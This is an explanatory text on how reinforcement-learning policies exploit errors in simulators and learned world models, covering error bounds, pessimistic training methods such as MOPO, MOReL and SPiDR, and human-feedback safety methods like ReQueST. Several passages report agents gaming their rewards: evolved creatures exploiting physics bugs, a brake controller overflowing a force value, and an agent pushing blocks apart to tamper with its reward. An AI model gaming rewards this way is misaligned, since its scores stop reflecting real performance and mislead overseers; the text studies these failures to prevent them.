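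### Why the best simulated score is usually too high

Suppose an engineer tries 1,000 policies in a simulator, and each would earn 50 points in the real world. The simulator is right on average, but random errors shift each policy's score with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best simulated score will be about 82, of which 32 points are error. With a million policies, the best score would be about 99.

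Real policies differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest simulated score helps somewhat. If the true scores and the simulator's errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 1,000 simulated scores will be about 46 points above the average. About half of that lead will be real, so the engineer gets a better policy than average, but its simulated score is about 23 points too high. Running the policy through the simulator again does not reveal the problem, because the same error raises its score every time.

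Reinforcement learning also moves the policy toward whatever raised its score at each update, rather than just picking the best of a random batch. Training therefore pushes the policy toward dangerous actions that errors make look profitable and away from good actions that errors make look bad. As a result, the model systematically overestimates how well the trained policy performs, even if its errors were random across the whole model.

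### Physics bugs that learners have found

In the 1990s, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of connected blocks and selected the ones that moved best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, reports that some of them exploited errors in the simulator. Its time-stepping method was accurate for ordinary motion but not for very fast motion, and some swimmers gained free energy from the error by twitching small body parts quickly. Some jumpers knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air.

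In a later project, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, to save computing. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and when the simulator pushed them back out, it added energy that made the creatures vibrate across the floor.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning find similar bugs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) recounts how two teams learned to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo simulator. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, so the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it went through the wall and the seekers could not use it.

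In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Evolution almost immediately produced controllers with nearly perfect scores, which made Feldt suspicious. They braked so hard that the number for the force overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. These controllers had the best safety scores but would have been among the most destructive if used on a real aircraft.

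Programmers can fix each bug they find, but the search then exploits another. When a computer scientist and a group of physicists looked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists corrected their energy model, the search found another arrangement that broke the laws of physics, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration. The anecdote collection notes that these exploits are also useful because they reveal faults that would otherwise stay in the simulator.

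People noticed these exploits because they looked absurd or scored implausibly well. Smaller errors are harder to catch. If a simulator overstates a tire's grip by 10%, a policy can learn to take corners about 5% too fast, and a video of the simulated car will look normal.

### The VizDoom experiment

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) documented the best-known case of a policy exploiting errors in a learned world model. It used a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the player must dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved at an average score of 750.

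"World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train a world model that also predicted whether the player would die. It then evolved a small controller entirely inside this model and tested the controller in the real game.

In some rollouts, early controllers moved in a way that kept the monsters from shooting at all. If a fireball began to form, they moved in a way that made it disappear. Neither is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller received the model's internal memory as an input, as if a player could read the game engine's memory. This made it easier for the controller to find movements that caused errors it could exploit.

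To counter this, they made the model less predictable. The model assigns probabilities to several possible next images, and a setting called the temperature, τ, controls how randomly the program chooses among them. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. The table gives the average survival time and its standard deviation.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
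|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers were almost perfect in the model and slightly worse than random play in the real game. A longer version of the paper, *World Models* (2018), explains that at a temperature of 0.10 the model got stuck predicting that no fireball would appear. The monsters therefore did not shoot no matter what the controller did, so it did not have to exploit anything to score well.

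At a temperature of 1.15, the generated game was harder than the real one. Fireballs could move erratically, and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. A controller that coped with this survived even longer in the real game. At 1.30, the generated game was so hard that the controller learned less from it. Its average survival time in the real game fell, but its results varied much less from game to game. The higher temperature could be better where a single bad run matters more than the average.

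The scores inside the model didn't show which temperature was best, and choosing by them would have selected the worst one. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by testing in the real game. Failures in Doom are harmless, but testing the two lowest settings on a real machine would have meant about 200 accidents.

Language models used as world models can also give rewards by mistake. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes a text adventure in which the agent tried to dance in a closet. The world model treated dancing there as impossible but still added ten points to the score. From this one error, the agent concluded that silly actions earn points, and it tried singing next. The example does not show how often such errors occur.

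### How much a wrong model can cost

The possible damage depends on how wrong the model is and how far ahead the policy looks. A common measure of a model's error is the *total variation distance*. For one state s and action a, it is

½ Σ |T(s′|s,a) − T̂(s′|s,a)|

where T and T̂ are the real and predicted probabilities of each next state s′. If a step along a ledge really ends in a fall 3% of the time and the model predicts 1%, the distance for that step is 0.02. In what follows, δ is the largest such distance for any state and action.

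The *simulation lemma*, a standard result that Kearns and Singh introduced, limits how much a policy's value can differ between the model and reality. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the model gets the rewards right, it states that

|V − V̂| ≤ γδ/(1−γ)²

where V and V̂ are the policy's real and predicted values. With an effective horizon of h = 1/(1−γ) steps, the right side equals δh(h−1), so the bound grows roughly with the square of the horizon. For δ = 0.01, it is 0.9 points when h is 10 and 99 points when h is 100. When h is 1,000, it is 9,990 points, which is useless because no policy can earn more than 1,000.

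Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the exact worst case by tracking how much probability the two worlds still share. Imagine two copies of a robot that start in the same state and follow the same policy, one in reality and one in the model. If their random outcomes match as often as possible, the chance that they part at any step is at most δ. After t steps, they are still together with a probability of at least (1−δ)^t, and until they part, they earn the same. At worst, one then earns 1 point per step and the other earns nothing. The difference in value is therefore at most

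B = Σ γ^t [1 − (1−δ)^t] = h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ)

For δ = 0.01, B is about 0.8 when h is 10, 50 when h is 100 and 909 when h is 1,000.

Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches this bound, which proves that no smaller bound is possible. In one world, the robot stays forever in a state that gives 1 point per step. In the other, it has a probability δ at each step of falling into a state that gives no points and has no exit. If the second world is the real one, the model has left out a small chance of irreversible harm, which is as damaging as an error of this size can be.

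If a model's estimate of a policy's value can be off by up to B in either direction, training in that model can choose a policy that is up to 2B worse in the real world than the best policy. The gap reaches 2B when the model underestimates the best policy by B and overestimates the chosen one by B.

Nobody can measure δ for a real robot, because it is the largest error over every state and action, including those that no recording covers. A model can have a tiny average error on test recordings and still have a δ close to 1. The lemma is therefore better for understanding how errors grow than for certifying a particular model.

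### Reversed rankings

An inaccurate prediction does no harm if the model still ranks policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation by rankings. Two models, T and T′, are exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

where J is a policy's expected discounted reward. One of the models can be reality.

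In the slippery version of Cliff Walking, for example, the edge route saves two points per crossing, but a fall loses 100. If the robot falls once in 100 crossings in the simulator, it loses an average of one point per crossing to falls, so the edge route is better by one point. If it falls once in 25 crossings in the real world, it loses an average of four points, so the edge route is worse by two. The simulator includes falls, but underestimating their rate by three percentage points is enough to make the wrong route score higher.

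The main theorem states that such reversals almost always exist. A model is *trivial* if every policy has the same value in it, and two models are *equivalent* if they rank every pair of policies the same way. Any two models that are neither trivial nor equivalent are exploitable, provided the set of policies contains at least one policy together with every slight change to that policy's action probabilities.

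The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the policy's value in one model and lowers it in the other, then making a small change in that direction and another in the opposite direction gives a reversed pair of policies. If no such change exists for any policy in the set, the two models agree about every small improvement. Because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, this agreement extends to every pair of policies. The models are then equivalent, which the theorem has excluded.

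Reversals can also involve policies that a sensible training method could produce. The theorem also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best one, and for policies that hardly ever act at random. It does not apply when engineers choose from a short list of fixed policies, but the paper found no general condition that rules out reversals there either.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Even without the theorem, models that are not equivalent rank some pair of policies differently, though possibly only because one ranks them equal and the other does not. The theorem adds that the models must rank some pair in opposite orders. It does not show that this reversal is large or that training will find it.

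### The safe horizon

To exclude harmless reversals, the paper also defines a weaker property. Two models are *ε-exploitable* if they disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε in both directions:

J_T(π) − J_T(π′) > ε and J_T′(π′) − J_T′(π) > ε

The simulation lemma gives a condition that rules this out. Adding the two inequalities and regrouping the terms gives

[J_T(π) − J_T′(π)] + [J_T′(π′) − J_T(π′)] > 2ε

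Each bracket compares one policy's value in the two models, so Lobel and Parr's bound limits each to B. If B is at most ε, the sum cannot exceed 2ε, so there is no reversal of that size.

Setting B equal to ε and multiplying out gives a quadratic equation in h:

δh² − δ(1+ε)h − ε(1−δ) = 0

Its positive solution is the *safe horizon*:

H(ε,δ) = [(1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

As long as the effective horizon is no longer than H, no two policies can have a reversal larger than ε in both models.

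For rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is 11 steps if δ is 0.01 and 101 steps if δ is 0.0001, so a model has to be 100 times as accurate to make the safe horizon about ten times as long. Dreamer 4's effective horizon of 333 steps would require a δ of about 1 in 110,000.

The guarantee is weaker when one outcome is much worse than the others, because ε is measured in units of the full range of rewards. In Cliff Walking, rewards run from −100 to −1, so ε = 1 allows reversals of 99 points, nearly the penalty for a fall. The two routes differ by two points, and ruling out reversals larger than that would require an ε of about 0.02. The safe horizon would then be only 2 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 15 for δ = 0.0001.

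Engineers can always meet the condition by lowering the discount factor, but the policy may then give almost no weight to a cliff 20 steps away.

These are worst-case bounds, and real reversals can be much smaller. The paper compares four pairs of models with three states each and an effective horizon of 10. Two pairs had no reversal, although the bounds allowed up to 7.83 and 5.58 points. The largest reversals in the other two were 0.66 and 4.35 points, against bounds of 8.79 and 8.52. Of these two, the pair with the larger δ had the smaller reversal, so δ alone poorly predicts how exploitable a particular model is. The results also assume a finite number of states and actions, whereas a robot's position and speed vary continuously.

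### Evidence of small gaps

Spieler and Behnke checked whether a version of Dream-MPC that plans with Dreamer's world model exploits errors in that model. They compared predicted and actual rewards on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which a simulated two-link arm has to swing itself upright, using three separately trained agents and ten test episodes for each. The differences were "quite small", even though this version had no penalty for uncertain predictions.

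They suggest two reasons. The planner looked only 15 steps ahead, and it made a new plan at every step. A third likely reason is that the agent kept collecting new experience during training, so the model had data from the states the policy visited.

This result comes from one simulated task, and Spieler and Behnke caution that models of other environments may be less accurate. They also cite evidence that TD-MPC2, which the main version of their method uses, overestimates the value of its actions. The result is compatible with the theorem, which shows only that reversals exist. A planner that plans only a short way ahead and often checks its predictions may never encounter a large reversal.

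Replanning protects a robot only if it can recover from the first mistake. An arm that swings too far can swing back, but a robot that steps onto ice because its model predicted firm ground may fall before it can replan. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a planner's next action reflects the model's errors, while a policy trained in imagination learns those errors into its network and value estimates, where a new observation does not remove them.

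### Shorter rollouts and fresh data

Developers can limit exploitation by keeping imagined rollouts short and starting each one from a recorded situation. If δ is 0.01, a rollout has at least a 95% chance of matching reality after 5 steps, but the guarantee falls to 61% after 50 steps and below 1% after 500. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls exploitation the characteristic failure of training in a model and describes a robot-training method, WoVR, that uses this approach. WoVR starts rollouts from selected key moments and keeps updating the world model along with the policy.

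Even with short rollouts, the policy can exploit errors in the estimated value of what happens after the last imagined step. The survey also recommends training only on imagined experience that the model's data support. It warns that too strict a limit discards useful experience, while too loose a limit includes states the model cannot predict.

Training draws the policy toward situations where the model predicts better results than the real environment would give. If the policy alternates between imagined and real practice, as the early Dreamer agents did, the new real data come from those situations and correct the errors that matter most. *World Models* had proposed this cycle for harder tasks.

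*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) tested such a cycle in a video game where teams of heroes fight, using imagined episodes 1,400 steps long. The model made errors in the situations the policy reached, and data from new real games corrected them. The model also awarded too many experience points, so the researchers reduced the reward for them. With this change, long episodes and a reward for winning, the policy won about one third of real games when it played one of the two sides.

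This repair works well for a video game, but with a dangerous machine, the recording needed to correct the model may be of a crash. Underestimates can also persist, because the policy avoids actions that the model wrongly rates as bad and so never collects the data that would correct those ratings.

### Correcting a model with human judgment

People can often see that a prediction is wrong without trying it out. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, use this to repair a world model with no further real experience. A person compares two imagined transitions and chooses the more realistic one. If ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to them, it predicts that the person will choose the first with probability

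1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ₀ − ℓ₁))

Training adjusts the model to make the person's actual choices more likely, which raises the probability of realistic transitions and lowers that of impossible ones.

People who compare robots in a simulator have to be asked which movement could really happen, so that they will reject impossible ones. If they are asked which robot did better, they may pick one that reached the exit of a maze quickly by passing through a wall, and so reinforce the exploit.

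Each comparison carries little information. Training a model from scratch took about a million randomly chosen comparisons to match training on 1,000 recorded transitions. *RENEW* therefore trains several models and requests comparisons mainly for situations where their predictions disagree. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons chosen this way raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while 1,600 random ones raised it to 93.2%. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, targeted comparisons improved the model but random ones made it worse.

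In these tests, a program that knew the true rules made every comparison in place of people, without the mistakes they would make. The team also measured the model's accuracy, not whether policies stopped exploiting it. A few wrong transitions out of a hundred can still be enough for a policy to exploit.

The method avoids real accidents altogether, which collecting fresh data cannot do, but it works only for errors that people can see. Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim it at obvious violations, such as objects that vanish or pass through each other. A person watching a simulated robot cross a wet floor would probably not notice that the friction coefficient is 0.6 when it should be 0.4.

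## Making the learner avoid what its models are unsure about

Bhamidipaty and colleagues used disagreement among several models to decide which predictions a person should check. A training program can also use that disagreement without a person, by training the policy to avoid situations where the models disagree. This is a form of *pessimism*, which means training a policy as if uncertain outcomes were bad. It counteracts model exploitation because a policy exploits a model's error only if the error makes an action look better than it is.

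Agents that explore usually seek out what their models are unsure about. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that optimism helps an agent in contact with the real environment, because if it overrates an unfamiliar action, it will try the action and collect data that can correct the estimate. An agent that learns only from recordings cannot make that correction in training, so it would first act on the overestimate at deployment.

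To measure uncertainty, developers often train several models on the same recordings, each starting from different random weights. The models make similar predictions where there is plenty of data and tend to diverge where there is little. *Ensemble disagreement* is how much their predictions differ for the same situation and action.

### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, changed only the reward that the policy receives in the model:

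r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets how much that error counts.

Suppose a robot earns 100 points for crossing a yard and loses one point per step. A gravel path takes 14 steps, so it is worth 86 points. A shortcut takes 8 steps, four of them on wet grass, and the model values it at 92. The recordings contain many steps on gravel and few on grass, so u is 2 for each step on grass and 0.1 for every other step. The penalty is then 1.4λ for the path and 8.4λ for the shortcut.

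| λ | Path | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| 0.5 | 85.3 | 87.8 |
| 1 | 84.6 | 83.6 |
| 5 | 79.0 | 50.0 |

The robot switches to the path once λ exceeds about 0.86. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether the grass is really slippery.

Yu and colleagues prove that if u is never smaller than the model's true error, and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized score in the model cannot exceed its real score. Raising the penalized score in training therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the real score. The proof uses λ = γr_max/(1−γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an estimated error of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from a step's reward, almost the most a step can give.

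Computing the true error would require knowing the real dynamics, so Yu and colleagues use an estimate. Each model in the ensemble predicts the next state with a standard deviation, and they take the largest standard deviation across the models as u. This choice also penalizes outcomes that are random but well understood. They set λ by hand and acknowledge that their estimate of u has no theoretical guarantee.

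The penalty was most useful when the policy had to go beyond its recordings. In one test, the recordings showed a simulated four-legged "ant" running forward, and the new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The policy averaged 2,531 points with the penalty and 14 with the same kind of training without it. The best recorded run would have earned 2,312 on the new task. But on one set of recordings of a hopping robot, the penalty lowered the score from 56 to 24. Imitating those recordings scored 112.

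### Ending the rollout

In the same month, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, proposed a stricter rule. They train several models f₁, f₂, … and compute their largest disagreement:

disc(s, a) = max |f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)|

If the models' disagreement exceeds a threshold, the imagined rollout moves to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where every step gives a reward of −κ. Training therefore penalizes uncertainty as if it were irreversible harm. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward from entering HALT is −100, so the robot in the yard would give up the shortcut if the models disagreed too much about a single step on it.

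Yu and colleagues argue that their softer penalty has an advantage because it lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar ground. That is reasonable if the worst outcome is a bump, but the hard stop is more appropriate if one of those steps might lead over a cliff.

Kidambi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a policy's score with the HALT rule can exceed its real score. If the model has the starting states right and its error is at most α wherever the rollout may continue, the excess is at most 2γR·α/(1−γ)², where rewards lie between −R and R. As with the simulation lemma, long horizons weaken the result. For α = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the limit is 198 points, almost the full 200 points between the worst and best possible scores.

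The practical results were better than this bound suggests. Without the HALT rule, policies for three of the four simulated robots often got worse after a few hundred rounds of training, which Kidambi and colleagues attribute to the policies exploiting the model. With the rule, the policies improved almost steadily, and their scores in the model never substantially exceeded their scores in the test environment.

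HALT deters the learner only if it is worse than the alternatives. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar rule but gives the final state a reward of zero. That works when ordinary steps earn points. In Cliff Walking, where every move loses a point, a robot could learn to seek out uncertainty because stopping there would lose fewer points than walking on.

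### Planning for the worst model

An older approach, which dates back to at least 2005, needs no penalty. In a *robust decision process*, the designer specifies a set 𝓜 of models that could be true and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max_π min_{m∈𝓜} J(π, m)

*Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) notes that this problem is NP-hard for general sets, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Researchers therefore usually assume that the set is *rectangular*. In the common version of this assumption, each state and action has its own list of possible outcomes, and the worst case can combine any choice from one list with any choice from the others. An algorithm can then find the worst outcome one step at a time:

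V(s) = max_a min_P [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′)V(s′)]

where P ranges over the possible outcome probabilities for that state and action.

The two-door example from the discussion of domain randomization shows the effect of this assumption. The pit is behind either the left door or the right one, and the robot can earn 300 points by staying outside for 1,000 steps. If 𝓜 contains only these two worlds, a robot that flips a coin to choose a door can expect 500 points in either, so even the robust policy picks a door at random. A rectangular set must also include a world with pits behind both doors, even if the designer knows that world is impossible. Opening a door earns nothing there, so the robust policy keeps the robot safely outside.

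In other problems, this extra caution is wasteful. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a simple check for a looser version of the assumption. A problem passes if no unknown parameter affects what happens in more than one state. A problem where the floor's friction coefficient is unknown fails because friction affects every step. A rectangular set would let the floor be slippery wherever the robot needs grip and sticky wherever it needs to slide.

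### What followed the 2020 methods

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combined MOPO's penalty with PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and applied the result to real robots.

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) questioned why the penalties help. It replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, and training still failed. The cause was the short rollouts that these methods use to limit errors. Some states appear only as the last step of a rollout, so the policy never acts from them during training and nothing corrects an inflated estimate of their value. A penalty based purely on model error would be zero in this experiment, because the true dynamics have no error.

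### SPiDR

The methods from 2020 reduce the reward where their models are unsure. *SPiDR* (sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization), by researchers at ETH Zurich, Caltech and Johns Hopkins, instead adds a penalty to the safety cost, based on how much a set of randomized simulators disagree.

Ordinary domain randomization can produce a policy that exceeds its safety budget even when every simulator is almost accurate. Suppose the higher-reward action of two leads to an unsafe state 55% of the time in every simulator and 60% of the time in reality, while the other action does so 50% of the time in simulation and 55% in reality. If the budget allows 55%, training will favor the higher-reward action, which exceeds the budget at deployment. The same problem can be constructed with any smaller gap between simulation and reality.

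The paper limits how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

C_real(π) ≤ E[C_ξ(π)] + γL/(1−γ) · E[D_ξ(s, a)]

The first term is the policy's average cost across the randomized simulators, where ξ stands for one simulator's parameters. D_ξ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states. If both next states are certain, this is the distance between them. D_ξ is averaged over the states and actions the policy visits in simulation. L measures how sharply the expected future cost can change between neighboring states.

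If the right side stays within the budget, so does the real cost. But nobody can compute D_ξ without data from the real system. SPiDR replaces it with the variance of the next states that n randomized simulators predict, summed over all the numbers that describe the state:

v(s, a) = Σ_j Var(s′₁ⱼ, …, s′ₙⱼ)

The cost used in training is then c(s, a) + λv(s, a). The algorithm works as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of randomized simulators to practice in, and n additional ones for each of them.
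2. The policy chooses an action in its practice simulator, which computes the next state, the reward and the cost.
3. The n additional simulators compute the next state from the same starting point and action.
4. The program calculates v from their answers and adds λv to the cost.
5. The rollout continues from the practice simulator's own next state.
6. A constrained learning algorithm improves the policy while keeping the average penalized cost within the budget.

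In the yard, suppose five simulators predict that a step on the grass will move the robot 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 centimeters ahead. The variance of these predictions is 0.02 square meters, so with λ = 50 the step adds 1 to the cost. On gravel, the predictions are evenly spaced from 29 to 31 centimeters, so a step adds only 0.0025. The four steps of the grass shortcut therefore add 4, while the whole gravel path adds about 0.04. A budget of 2 rules out the shortcut, even if the robot never fell there in simulation.

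### Tests on a race car and a walking robot

The team trained policies in simulation and ran them on two real machines. One was a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or leaving an arena. The other was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands to walk and turn without moving any joint past 75% of its limit. The team ran five trials of each policy on the car and ten on the robot.

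Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the safety budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real machines. SPiDR's policies stayed within it. They also did better at the car's task, because the other policies often drove too fast and overshot the target. On the Go1, performance dropped by similar amounts from simulation to reality under the two methods.

RAMU, an existing robust method, followed the commands in 12% of the Go1 trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. The comparison favors SPiDR because RAMU trained in a single simulator without randomization, which the researchers suggest is the main reason it failed. They also suggest that the two approaches could be combined.

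Two simpler remedies were not enough. In a simulated version of the car task, widening the range of a throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make ordinary randomization safe. Training with a budget of zero reduced the real car's cost but left it over the limit, partly because the learning algorithm could not find a policy that met such a strict budget. A lower budget also makes the policy more cautious everywhere, while SPiDR adds caution mainly where the simulators disagree.

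In three simulated tasks, eight or more simulators were enough to keep the safety cost within its limit, and training took only slightly longer with up to 32.

These are good results for average safety costs, which a few trials can estimate when unsafe events are frequent and mild. For example, a joint that briefly moves too far usually does no lasting damage. But so few trials provide little evidence about accidents that happen once in 1,000 runs.

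### What the guarantee depends on

*SPiDR* proves that a policy which meets the budget with the full theoretical penalty also meets it in reality. The practical algorithm has this guarantee only if λv is at least as large as that penalty. In six simulated tasks, the average λv exceeded the actual gap in cost, though only barely for a walking humanoid. The *SPiDR* conference poster describes ensemble disagreement as "a good heuristic".

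The mathematical justification for the heuristic rests on two assumptions. The first is that the real machine behaves much like the average of the randomized simulators. The measure used to compare them becomes infinite if the machine can do something that is impossible in every simulator. The second is that the simulators' predictions always vary by some minimum amount. If all the simulators give the same answer, which can happen when they all omit the same hazard, v is zero and no choice of λ can help.

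L also has to be finite, which is a natural assumption when cost rises gradually, as when a car drives closer to a wall at speed. At the edge of a cliff, moving one centimeter can raise the cost from zero to that of a fall, so L and the penalty needed for the guarantee are enormous.

Choosing λ takes judgment. The researchers first pick a range in which λv is about as large as the ordinary cost. They then start with the largest value on the real machine and lower it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first run is safe only if the starting value was cautious enough, and each later run trades some of the safety margin for performance. Tangri and Calliess tuned λ separately for each of three simulated tests, in which SPiDR stayed safe but earned less than their own method. They point out that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the particular policy it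 produces.

Finally, at least one policy has to meet the penalized budget. If every route across the yard included four steps on grass, none would qualify at λ = 50. The researchers suggest either improving the simulator or learning cautiously on the real system. The second option brings back some of the exploration that simulation was meant to replace.

### Safe routes that the policy never takes

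If the wet grass is firm, the robot in the yard loses six points on every crossing until somebody deliberately tests the grass. Kidambi and colleagues note that their method can likewise mark a situation as unknown even when the model predicts it accurately, because nobody can guarantee that accuracy.

Sometimes the learner has to enter the uncertain region to do its task. In a simulated exercise where a cart swings up a pole and balances it, *SPiDR* found that the simulators disagreed most near the upright position, where small differences between them have large effects. Too strong a penalty for disagreement would discourage the learner from balancing the pole.

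Wider randomization makes this worse. If a prediction changes in proportion to an uncertain parameter, doubling that parameter's range quadruples the variance and therefore the penalty. Engineers who use wide ranges because they know little about a machine may end up with a policy too cautious to do much. Han and Feng observe that SPiDR used very limited randomization in training and warn that wide ranges can make its penalty too conservative.

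Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, questioned whether pessimism is necessary. They trained 100 world models on the same recordings and gave the policy a memory, so that it could infer during a run which model fitted best. Each imagined rollout used one model and ended when the ensemble became too uncertain, but training did not penalize the policy for uncertainty. On 12 standard sets of recordings of simulated walking robots, the method averaged 80.1 points, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. A small penalty barely changed the average, while a very large one reduced it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between sets, and on one of them a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

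The simplest example is a choice between two slot machines. The recordings show that the first pays out half the time. They contain nothing about the second. A sufficiently pessimistic policy always plays the first. The policy without a penalty tries the second for a while, then settles on whichever pays more. This policy loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if the second is much better.

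That policy explores after deployment, which is sensible when a bad try loses only one coin. A robot trained the same way might step onto the wet grass to find out whether it is slippery, and a fall could wreck the robot before it can use what it learned.

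## Learning to recognize danger from imagined accidents

Pessimism steers a policy away from outcomes that its models cannot predict, but not from outcomes that they predict perfectly and nobody has marked as bad. A simulator can compute that a vase falls and breaks, but the robot receives no penalty for this unless somebody has specified one. Specifying a penalty is easy for a cliff on a grid, but for a robot in a kitchen, programmers would have to list everything that could go wrong and describe it in terms of camera images.

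People can usually recognize an accident when they see one, so developers can show them accidents that happen only in a world model and train the agent on their judgments.

### ReQueST

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization".

1. Developers record behavior in the real environment, without any rewards, and train a world model on the recordings.
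2. A program composes imagined rollouts in the world model and shows them to a person.
3. The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels. Each label has a fixed reward, so the networks together form a *reward model*.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied with the reward model's predictions.
6. The agent acts in the real environment by planning. The world model predicts where each candidate plan leads, and the reward model scores the result.

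Random imagined behavior would waste much of the person's time, so the program searches for four kinds of rollout. It looks for ones on which the reward networks disagree, because a label there will change them most. It looks for the highest predicted rewards, which expose behavior that the reward model wrongly rates as good, and for the lowest, which add accidents to the training data. It also looks for rollouts unlike any that the person has already labeled. In each case it maximizes

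J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how well rollout τ fits the chosen kind and p(τ) is its probability according to the world model. A small λ allows strange rollouts that a person may not understand, and a large one keeps them realistic but possibly uninformative.

In one test, agents trained in one corner of a map and then started in the opposite corner, close to a trap. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents whose labels came only from rollouts in the training environment never learned about the trap and failed 75% of the time.

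This was an easy setting in two ways. A program that knew the right answers supplied the labels, and the recordings came from random movement, which could wreck a real machine. Reddy and colleagues suggested using safe human demonstrations instead of random movement.

### Apples at the edge of a cliff

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, tried this with real people. Their agent has a first-person view of a 3D arena and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a switch. In the cliff-edge version, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off.

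In the dangerous-blocks version, an agent can tamper with its reward. The distance between two red blocks determines an ordinary learner's reward, so the agent can push them apart and collect high rewards without eating anything. Touching a block counts as unsafe.

Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring, told to visit and look at everything but stay out of danger. One contractor then spent 10 hours watching imagined clips and drawing a curve under each to rate the agent from moment to moment. The first 500 clips followed random actions, and the program generated 200 more to have very high or very low predicted rewards. To act, the finished agent imagined 128 random plans of 100 steps each, carried out the first half of the best one, and then planned again.

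At the cliff edge, the agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learner ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them contractors' mistakes while recording. In the other version, the standard learner mostly pushed the blocks apart. ReQueST's agent could still do the task because its rewards came from the model of human judgments instead of the blocks, although it often touched the blocks in the smaller arenas.

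Because the "real" environment was a video game, Rahtz and colleagues could choose the settings of their reward model by seeing how well the agent did in that environment, which a dangerous machine would not allow. They would have preferred to check the agent's safety in the world model first, but the world model's predictions did not stay coherent for a whole episode. Planning was also slow, taking about 15 minutes on 50 machines for a 15-second episode.

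The agent also exploited a handwritten bonus for eating apples. The bonus triggered when a high predicted reward suddenly dropped, as happens when the apple disappears. The agent sometimes earned it by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

### Learning about the cliff without a recorded fall

The recordings contained some falls because the contractors had made mistakes. Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording with an unsafe event, trained a new world model on the rest, collected new ratings of its clips and repeated the test. The agent's safety did not change significantly, even though the new model's training data contained no falls.

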